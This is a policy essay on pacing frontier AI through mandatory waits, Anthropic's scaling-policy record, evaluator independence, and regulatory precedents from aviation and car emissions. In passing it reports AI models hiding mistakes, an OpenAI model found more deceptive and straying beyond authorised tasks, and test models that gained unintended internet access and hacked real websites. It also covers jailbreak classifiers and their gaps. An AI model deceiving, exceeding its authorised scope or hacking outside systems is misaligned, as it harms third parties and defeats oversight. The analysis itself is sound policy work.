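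In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated how long these measures would delay AI progress. A 14-day wait, kept up while AI increasingly automates its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. The six-week delay in pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this. Research continues during the pretraining delay, so Anthropic may start in January with better methods than it had in November. Lifland's estimates are the middle of wide ranges.

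Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead from a delay that makes almost no difference to when somebody builds a dangerous system.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. This gap fits the race argument, and The Straits Times links it to pressure from investors and competitors. But Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment that may grow longer, so it may also have started short because nobody had tried the rule before.

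### A wait costs everyone the same

Suppose the law imposes a 60-day wait and each month of delay costs a developer $100m. Tarn Labs loses $200m whether it tests its model during the wait or does nothing. Its intensive safety programme costs $800m more than the basic one and doesn't shorten the wait. A careless rival also loses $200m but spends less on safety.

The wait does let a company do some safety work with less risk of falling behind its rivals. Suppose Tarn Labs finds that its new model hides mistakes when it helps with research, and a fix takes 45 days. Without a rule, a rival can use those 45 days to get ahead. Under a 60-day wait that applies to both companies, Tarn Labs can finish the fix before either company may use its new model for research. A 120-day fix would still put it 60 days behind. A uniform wait therefore helps companies that already want to fix their models more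 than it motivates those that don't.

People outside the companies can also use the extra time. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a slower pace lets cyberdefenders and legislators catch up, so someone could support it while opposing every substantive safety requirement. He thinks it might also suit people who want fast progress, because it could prevent a much harsher crackdown later. These benefits don't depend on developers using the extra time well.

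Developers would have a stronger incentive to fix safety problems if evidence of safety could shorten the wait. Suppose every developer must wait 90 days, or 30 if independent evaluators accept its evidence. Passing then saves 60 days, worth $200m at $100m a month. If the intensive programme raises the chance of passing from 30% to 80%, it brings in an extra $100m on average. That would pay for modest improvements but not for a programme that costs an extra $0.8bn. Passing would have to save 16 months to justify that cost.

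In a close race, the same 60 days could decide which company came first. If they did, passing would be worth $3bn, the difference between first and second place. The intensive programme would then bring in an extra $1.5bn, so Tarn Labs would choose it. The company would also have much more to gain from fooling the evaluators.

Alek Westover, also of the AI Futures Project, opposes tying the pace of development to evidence of safety for now. In Westover (2026), *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, he argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, so he thinks companies would probably continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. He adds that even perfect tests of each release might slow development too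 late and would miss other dangers, such as theft of the methods for building a model.

Westover also argues that if bad behaviour can stop a company's development, the company has a perverse incentive not to release its models or run them on tests where they might misbehave. Developers and the public could then learn less about what frontier systems do. A rule that rewards evidence of safety would need to make such tests compulsory, or companies could keep the reward by not looking for problems.

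Westover suggests stopgap rules that need little judgement, such as a six-month wait before any new model may help with AI research. Another option is a cap on the share of computing power that companies may use to improve capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to put something more durable in place.

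In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes the abilities to make systems safe, to measure how dangerous they are, and to hold back when necessary. A uniform wait requires only the last of these, while a wait that depends on evidence also requires good measurement. Westover thinks the second kind would fail because the measurement would not be good enough.

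Amodei's principles combine a fixed wait with thresholds that depend on safety, and Leicht likewise wants governments to combine different kinds of limit. Governments could do this by making every developer wait at least 60 days, and longer if its evidence was weak. A company that fooled the evaluators would still have to wait 60 days, and one that did good work would avoid the extra time. The extra time would have to be long enough to matter, since another month would have little effect on a company with a comfortable lead.

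### Who sets the pace?

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei's plan leaves too much power with the industry. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf doubts that evaluators would stay independent without that support. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply to work there, while evaluators who earn the same will depend on people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron before the energy company collapsed.

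Amodei's November essay asks Congress to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. A law could stop companies from dismissing evaluators they disliked. Congress would also have to decide who pays the evaluators and whether they may join the company afterwards. The current arrangement has produced some useful public information, such as METR's report in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But SE Gyges, a critic whom Karpf quotes, says that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

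Other critics point out that Anthropic's steps don't bind other developers. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei announced them, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Amodei hopes that good practices will spread anyway. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

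The writer Zvi Mowshowitz sees a risk that applicants will praise a practice mainly because they want the job. In Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Competition for staff may well spread practices that require little sacrifice, but a rival would need a stronger reason to give up months of progress.

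A law could slow every developer at once, but the White House has resisted. President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI, and some of his allies see them as an attempt by the leading companies to secure favourable rules. His former AI adviser David Sacks and House Speaker Mike Johnson both told the companies to slow themselves down. Basu (2026) writes in *Washington's AI paralysis* that any serious regulation would also have to survive Trump's veto, and that agreement is unlikely before early 2029.

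In the example, a company that followed Sacks's advice would lose money and its rival would gain, which is the race problem. The suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss, because companies that help write a rule can shape it to suit themselves. A waiting period that applied only at the frontier would at least give smaller competitors a chance to catch up.

Some critics think this approach is too timid. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85 after Amodei's second essay. Even if six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, adding 14 days for each generation would provide only 12 more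 weeks.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei replies that a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

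The size of the American lead also limits his own plan. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If they delayed each generation of models by a full 90 days and Chinese developers didn't slow down, the lead would be gone after two to four generations. Westover thinks much Chinese progress depends on copying American advances, so the lead might last longer. The tighter export controls Amodei wants could also extend it by slowing China's developers directly.

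## Whether conditional commitments have made AI companies fix problems

In September 2023, long before it argued for a slower pace, Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models if it couldn't protect them well enough. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. The period between is the closest thing to a test of the incentive argument at an AI company. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, its staff, or evaluators who worked with its permission.

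### How the safety levels worked

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy matched capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that crossed a threshold needed the safeguards of the next level. If Anthropic couldn't have those safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

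Anthropic's early models needed only ASL-2. At the next level, ASL-3, the deployment standard mainly required Anthropic to make it hard for people with modest resources and expertise to get a model's help in making chemical or biological weapons. The security standard required the company to protect its models' weights from theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and everything above it largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what much more capable models would need. Staff generally took the higher levels to mean protection against state-backed attackers.

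Anthropic also judged its own compliance. Anthropic (2026) reports that its October 2024 review of the policy's first year found several lapses. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. The company concluded that each lapse posed minimal risk. The next version of the policy allowed six months between tests instead of three.

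### Resistance to jailbreaks

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, and he led the drafting of its third version. In February 2026 he published an assessment of what the earlier versions had achieved. He was partly judging his own work, but he was frank about its failures.

He is most positive about resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. He believes Anthropic's models became harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons than they would have been without something very like the policy.

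Anthropic published its plan for these defences in October 2024. Access controls would decide which trusted users could have the standard safeguards adjusted. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would check each request and score the answer as the main model wrote it. Afterwards, a separate classifier that used little computing power would scan every conversation, and a stronger one would examine whatever looked suspicious. If someone still found a jailbreak, staff would retrain the classifiers against it. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, seven months after publishing the plan.

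Karnofsky writes that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy, but he thinks the policy mattered even more for coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decided who should be exempt, and made sure that partner companies selling the models used the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. A public goal backed by leadership made it harder for any of them to neglect the work.

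Writing up the safeguards helped too. Karnofsky says that when someone later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report.

Anthropic (2026) gives a similar account in its announcement of the policy's third version, saying that the policy led it to develop stronger safeguards, that it could afford them, and that some other companies have since added classifiers against biological weapons. The other companies' classifiers make the policy's effect harder to measure. If those companies copied Anthropic, the policy did even more good than Karnofsky claims. If they would have built classifiers anyway, perhaps Anthropic would have too.

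A blog post on computer security, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. The ASL-3 safeguards had been running for only fifteen months. Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The policy gave staff a strong reason to get a classifier working by a certain date, but apparently a weaker one to keep checking it for holes, since a hole that nobody found wouldn't cause a delay.

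Karnofsky isn't sure that preventing jailbreaks deserved as much effort as it received. He suggests that moderate resistance to jailbreaks on many subjects might have been more valuable than strong resistance on a few.

### Information security

The policy's effect on security is less clear. Karnofsky credits the policy with a company-wide push that built up the security team faster and drew more attention to protecting model weights. Much of the effort went into limiting how much data can leave the company's systems at once. Weights are enormous files, so a thief who can copy them out only slowly is more likely to be caught.

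He considers that a reasonable bet but worries that it drew effort away from the many small, dull improvements that protect a company against all kinds of attack. The thousands of security problems Anthropic found during its training delay suggest that plenty of that work remained.

Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required preventing even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such employees, and he suspects Anthropic would have met this easier version without the limits on outgoing data.

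On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to reduce the range of insiders its security standard had to protect against. The only insiders the policy had explicitly excluded before were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic calls the revision minor, and it may have been sensible, but the company made the standard easier to meet in the same month that it declared the standard met. If the standard had been set by law, a developer would have had to persuade someone else to change it.

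### Levels that nobody could reach

The higher levels were supposed to motivate the most important work but seem to have motivated very little. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky thought the only way to meet such a standard in time was to pause, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

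By his account, the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste money, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements didn't apply soon. This is close to the outcome in the worked example for a nearly impossible standard, where the company stops trying.

A company can also respond by finding that the threshold hasn't been crossed, an option the example left out. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that safeguards were on track. Announcing that a model had crossed the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop alone, which he thought would do the public little good. He doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable calls, though he was close to those decisions.

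A company is more tempted to deny that its model has crossed a threshold when admitting it would cost more. Suppose that a test of Tarn Labs' newest model gives a borderline result, and that announcing a crossing would cost the company $3bn in delays. If it announces that the model is below the threshold, there is a 20% chance that someone will later prove it wrong. A company interested only in profit would then admit the crossing only if being caught would cost more than $15bn. If it could meet the next level's requirements for $1bn, a penalty of just over $5bn would be enough. If better checking raised the chance of exposure to 60%, the same penalty would work even when an admission costs $3bn.

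Two of Anthropic's decisions loosely fit this pattern. In May 2025 it couldn't show whether its new model was above or below the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them anyway, at a cost it considered reasonable. Nine months later, after supporting an extensive laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

In February 2026 Anthropic faced a similar doubt about AI R&D-4, the threshold for models that can do all the work of a junior AI researcher. It decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. So it took precautions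 that it could manage while declining to say that the threshold had been crossed, but two decisions aren't enough to show what it would have done if the next step had been a long pause.

### What version 3 replaced

Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks after that decision and gave three reasons. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so crossing one didn't convince other companies or governments to act. Washington had become hostile to regulation, and no company could meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

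Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding standards are now in the second group, and Anthropic won't commit to meeting them alone. For its own work, the company publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it grades itself on but may change. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk.

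| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises a pause if the next level's safeguards aren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Extends the time between tests from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two and adds one for weapons programmes run by states |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
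| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause alone and adds roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and states that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
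| 3.4 | July 2026 | Still in force in December |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes one conditional pause. The company will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then need a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. The condition about competitors will rarely hold when the leading companies are only months apart.

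Karnofsky thinks the new goals may motivate staff better than the old threat of a pause because people can reach them. He now believes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He thinks the old policy motivated staff mostly because everyone knew the leadership had publicly endorsed a target. Missing it would embarrass the company and show up in people's performance reviews. He concedes that this kind of pressure is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training models.

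The early results are mildly encouraging. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It had moderate confidence of succeeding by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Finding jailbreaks doesn't fix them, but the new method might help Anthropic catch the next gap in less than eleven months.

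Anthropic also met a goal to launch "moonshot" research projects on security by April, and then replaced it with more detailed goals. Launching a project is easy and is little evidence that the model weights are safer. In August the weights still had only ASL-3 protection, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### A promise withdrawn before it applied

Many readers of Karnofsky's assessment thought he had described the end of the policy, not an improvement to it. One critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, so that it couldn't give in to temptation later. Another argued that, when deciding where to work, people had relied on the promise to pause. Several objected that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

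Whether a company would keep its rule affects its incentive to do safety work as well as trust. In the worked example, an extra $0.8bn of safety work brought in an extra $2.5bn on average, because Tarn Labs couldn't continue without passing. If the company might abandon the rule once it became inconvenient, the work would pay off only in the cases where it would have kept the rule. A profit-seeking company would then do the work only if it saw at least a 32% chance of keeping the rule. If Anthropic's staff had doubted all along that the company would stop for years on its own, the higher levels would have given them little reason to hurry, even if the standards had been reachable.

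Karnofsky replied that nobody had designed the policies to produce a pause by one company. The early proposals included escape clauses, and he had always counted on governments to turn the promises into law. He accepted that Anthropic had let people get a different impression. He denied that the company can change the policy at any time, saying that he began pushing for this revision in February 2025 and it took a year.

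He thinks it was better to change the policy early and on principle than to wait until it required a pause and then invoke an escape clause. He expects that no frontier developer would pause for long because of a voluntary policy, so in his view Anthropic gave up no real constraint. If he is right, the critics are wrong about what the company lost in 2026, though they are right that the promise never gave it much incentive at the higher levels.

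Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule just before it takes effect. He also wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will always find reasons why it shouldn't. He now takes these policies seriously but not literally. He expects a company to adjust a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed it if the model seems dangerous. He thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases so far, which reflects well on their judgement more than on their rules.

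### The threshold arrives

The promise to pause would have faced its first real test within nine months. Version 3 kept a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

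In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold increase overall. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold increase. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily have this effect, because they would still have to wait for computing power.

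Anthropic's earlier reporting on this subject had been weak. METR, the evaluator that had worked with Karnofsky on the original idea of scaling policies, reviewed the February Risk Report in May. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared after the report was published. The report relied on an internal survey with too small a sample, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

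In August, Anthropic again rated the risk as low. By then it thought AI was accelerating its research, though not quite twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold. If they had, the August report understated the acceleration.

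On the same day, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, so the threshold lies well inside it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

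If Anthropic did understate the acceleration, it may have done so because admitting it would have hurt the company. The record fits that explanation and an honest mistake about equally well. METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six months before the August report, Version 3 had also removed the largest penalty for admitting a crossing. If fear of a mandatory pause had been the only cause of optimistic reports, those reports should have stopped by then.

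Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. An earlier draft of the filing had said that it "may imminently meet" it. The company explained, in a passage quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, that it based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

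The announcement is evidence against the simplest version of the worry about under-reporting, because Anthropic declared a crossing before its current models clearly required it to. But declaring a crossing had come to carry much lighter consequences. The old policy would have required a pause or slowdown at the comparable level. Under version 3.4, the main consequences are that Anthropic must do the security, monitoring and testing work in its own plan and, if it heavily redacts a Risk Report on such models, get an outside review of that report. Investors can also sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of a share prospectus, so Anthropic may have had more reason to disclose the crossing there than in a voluntary report.

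Twenty days after the filing, Amodei announced the training delay and the pause in general releases described in the previous section. Version 3.4 required either measure only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival would soon catch up. Amodei presented the measures as first steps towards the law he wants. The measures show that a developer will sometimes accept delays for safety work when no rule obliges it to, at least for a few weeks and while it is ahead of its rivals.

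### OpenAI's cancelled release

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

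This is the sequence that a safeguard requirement is supposed to produce. The model failed a test and the company lost its planned release, which gave it a strong commercial reason to find out what was wrong. A few weeks later, it had a model that it considered fit to sell.

The release alone doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the problems. Its engineers may have made the new model more honest, or only better at the tests that its predecessor failed. The company may also have judged the new model more leniently. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. This suggests that the standard didn't get easier, but it is again the company's own account. Outside evaluators could provide better evidence by giving both models the same tests, including new ones that OpenAI's engineers hadn't seen.

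### From a company's promise to a law

Anthropic wrote its own test, judged the results and could change the rules. A law would give at least some of those jobs to other people, so Anthropic's record is a better guide to some parts of a law than to others.

Legislators now know that a developer can run filters against weapons advice on widely used products without ruining its business. This matters because Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety measure would slow the industry, and that it is much easier to require something companies already do. GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. However, turning voluntary safeguards into legal requirements could also discourage companies from developing them, because a company that prefers weak rules and expects every successful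 safeguard to become compulsory has a reason not to build one.

The record is much weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a rule it disliked. Anthropic employs many people who care about safety, and Karnofsky says that policies like this one depend on such people for most of their effect. A company that adopted one for appearances would probably drop it once it became burdensome. The success with jailbreaks therefore doesn't show that the same requirement would work on a reluctant developer, which might try only to satisfy the letter of the rule.

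A law might work at the higher levels even though voluntary commitments failed there. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause largely because its rivals wouldn't have stopped. A law could hold all of them to the same standard, at least within one country, so a pause would set each company back far less against its rivals. But a law couldn't make an impossible security standard achievable. If the penalty for admitting that a model had crossed a threshold was a long halt, companies would also have more reason to hide it, so a law would need better judges of whether a threshold had been crossed than a voluntary policy does.

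So far the outside judges have depended on Anthropic's cooperation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Anthropic gave METR much more access for the assessment published in November, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and publishing the details could have sped up the race. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could read it all without publishing it.

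An outside judge would also have to look for problems that the company had missed. Mowshowitz describes a test at Anthropic in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic discovered this only when the incidents at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. A reward for honest reporting would not have revealed the problem earlier, because nobody at the company knew about it.

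## What bans and conditional rules did in other industries

Anthropic's record covers one company over less than three years. Governments have applied bans and conditional rules to other industries for much longer, and economists and historians have studied the results. Five cases that began in the United States in the 1970s differ in what a company or researcher could do to get permission to continue.

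### Supersonic flight and a ban based on speed

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that reach the ground as a sonic boom. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested the effect on the public in the 1960s and 1970s, it met a strong backlash. In 1973 it banned civil aircraft from flying over the United States faster than Mach 1, the speed of sound. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency had no good way to monitor or control booms at the time, and researchers couldn't identify an acceptable level, so the agency limited speed even though its aim was to protect people from noise.

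The ban on supersonic flight applied to quiet aircraft as well as loud ones, and it included no condition for lifting it. The FAA could authorise individual test flights in limited areas. It created this exception partly so that a future aircraft could show that supersonic flight was possible without a boom reaching the ground. But proving that its aircraft was quiet didn't give a company the right to carry passengers at supersonic speed.

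Research continued, much of it at public expense. NASA studied Mach cutoff, a technique in which the pilot flies at a speed and altitude where the atmosphere bends the shock waves back upwards, so people on the ground hear at most a low rumble. Boom Supersonic, a private company, demonstrated the technique in February 2025 under a special authorisation. NASA also built the X-59, an experimental aircraft shaped to soften the boom to a "thump". It made a test flight in March 2026 (AIN, *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, 2026).

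The ban therefore didn't stop work on quieter aircraft, though it gave companies little reason to pay for that work. It's hard to tell how much sooner they would have succeeded under a noise limit, because supersonic airliners had other problems. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, two years before the ban. Concorde, the British-French airliner, could legally fly supersonic over the Atlantic, but it burned a lot of fuel, and no company had built a successor by the time it retired in 2003. A quiet aircraft could have served more routes if the law had allowed it, but its makers would still have had to make it cheaper to fly.

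In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to replace the ban with a noise standard. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). Under the proposal, an operator could fly faster than sound if the boom's pressure at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. The operator could choose how to meet the limit but would have to convince the FAA, through measurements or modelling, that it could. The FAA also plans a rule on takeoff and landing noise, and AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* reports that the agency hopes to finish both rules by mid-2027. Congress has also been considering the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for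 Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

The proposed limit rewards keeping the boom away from the ground, but not yet making it softer. The FAA wants more research before it allows aircraft that use the X-59's approach to exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, and it doesn't expect an international standard for such aircraft before 2031. A regulator that replaces a ban with a performance standard may still need years to work out how much of the hazard people will accept.

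### Car exhaust and a deadline nobody could yet meet

In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut new cars' carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by 90% by 1975, and their nitrogen oxide emissions by 90% by 1976. No car on sale could meet these limits. Economists call such a law a technology-forcing rule because it sets a deadline for performance that no existing product can deliver.

Earlier emission rules had required only what existing technology could do, and progress had been slow. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay emission controls (*International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, D.C. Circuit, 1973). A settlement then barred the industry from sharing its research on emissions. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how this left the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with little information when it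 had to judge what the companies could achieve.

The companies said that the law asked too much. Lee Iacocca, a Ford executive, warned in 1970 that it could do "irreparable damage to the American economy", as Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, report. Congress had allowed for the possibility that the companies were right. The EPA's administrator could postpone the 1975 limits by one year, but only if four conditions held:

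- The delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The companies had made every good-faith effort to comply.
- The company asking for the delay had shown that the technology wasn't available in time.
- A study by the National Academy of Sciences, and any other evidence, didn't suggest otherwise.

Five companies applied for a one-year delay in the spring of 1972. The EPA had data on 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the required 50,000 miles. The administrator, William Ruckelshaus, still refused, because he thought the companies could probably improve the technology in the time left. Four of them went to court. In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit told him to reconsider, and to take into account that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. Granting one by mistake would mean a year of dirtier air,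 but refusing by mistake could shut down factories in an industry that supported more than a quarter of American workers outside farming.

By then the technology had improved. Six of General Motors' newer test cars had completed 50,000 miles, three within the limits and two very close to them. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints Ruckelshaus's second decision, which shows how he tried to judge claims from companies with "an obvious interest in painting a dark picture".

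The main dispute was about catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in exhaust into less harmful gases. Chrysler reported that up to 40% of its converters had failed. But it had deliberately overstressed the engine in its tests, and parts broke about ten times as often as on the road. EPA staff also found that companies had counted almost any physical damage as a failure. Some converters that had partly melted still removed more than 70% of hydrocarbons and 90% of carbon monoxide.

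Ruckelshaus took the carmakers' fears about mass production more seriously because some of their suppliers also warned that production could go wrong. He gave weight to those warnings because the suppliers wanted to sell converters and would lose money from a delay.

His staff then estimated how much of its model range, by sales, each company could almost certainly get approved under the original limits. The share was at least 93% for General Motors, 55% for Ford, 26% for American Motors and International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. The industry average was 66%. The companies faced the same deadline and knew roughly the same science, so the differences suggest that the technology was more available than some of them claimed. But 66% wasn't enough to meet demand for new cars.

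Ruckelshaus granted the extra year in April 1973 but required the companies to cut emissions in the meantime. Cars sold in most of the country could emit only about half as much as 1974 models, a limit most cars could meet without a converter. Cars sold in California, about a tenth of the market, had to meet limits that he expected would require converters on all of them. This let the companies learn to mass-produce converters without putting every factory at risk.

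### Honda's engine and what came after

While the American companies argued for more time, Honda had built an engine that met the limits without a catalytic converter. Much of this account comes from the company's own history, *Introducing the CVCC / 1972*. Honda had set up an air pollution laboratory of about thirty people in the 1960s. The company's founder, Soichiro Honda, saw the new standards as a chance for the newest carmaker to start on equal terms with its competitors.

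Honda's engineers found that an engine produced less pollution if it burned a mixture with more air and less fuel, but this mixture was hard to burn steadily. They added a small chamber in which a spark lit the fuel first, sending a jet of flame into the main cylinder. In December 1972, at an EPA laboratory in Michigan, a car with this engine became the first to pass the 1975 limits after 50,000 miles. Honda didn't yet make a big enough car, so its engineers had put the engine in a Nissan. Toyota was the first company to buy a licence for the technology.

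When one company meets a standard, a regulator still has to ask how fast others can follow. Honda's success disproved the claim that no engine could meet the limits, but it left open whether the industry could build ten million such cars by 1975. Ruckelshaus accepted that engines of this type worked, but he concluded that companies couldn't switch their factories in time to supply more than a fraction of the market.

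American carmakers introduced catalytic converters in 1975, but the full emissions cuts took longer. Congress postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits to 1981, and it relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. We can't tell from these delays whether the companies could have met the original dates, because they fought hard for more time.

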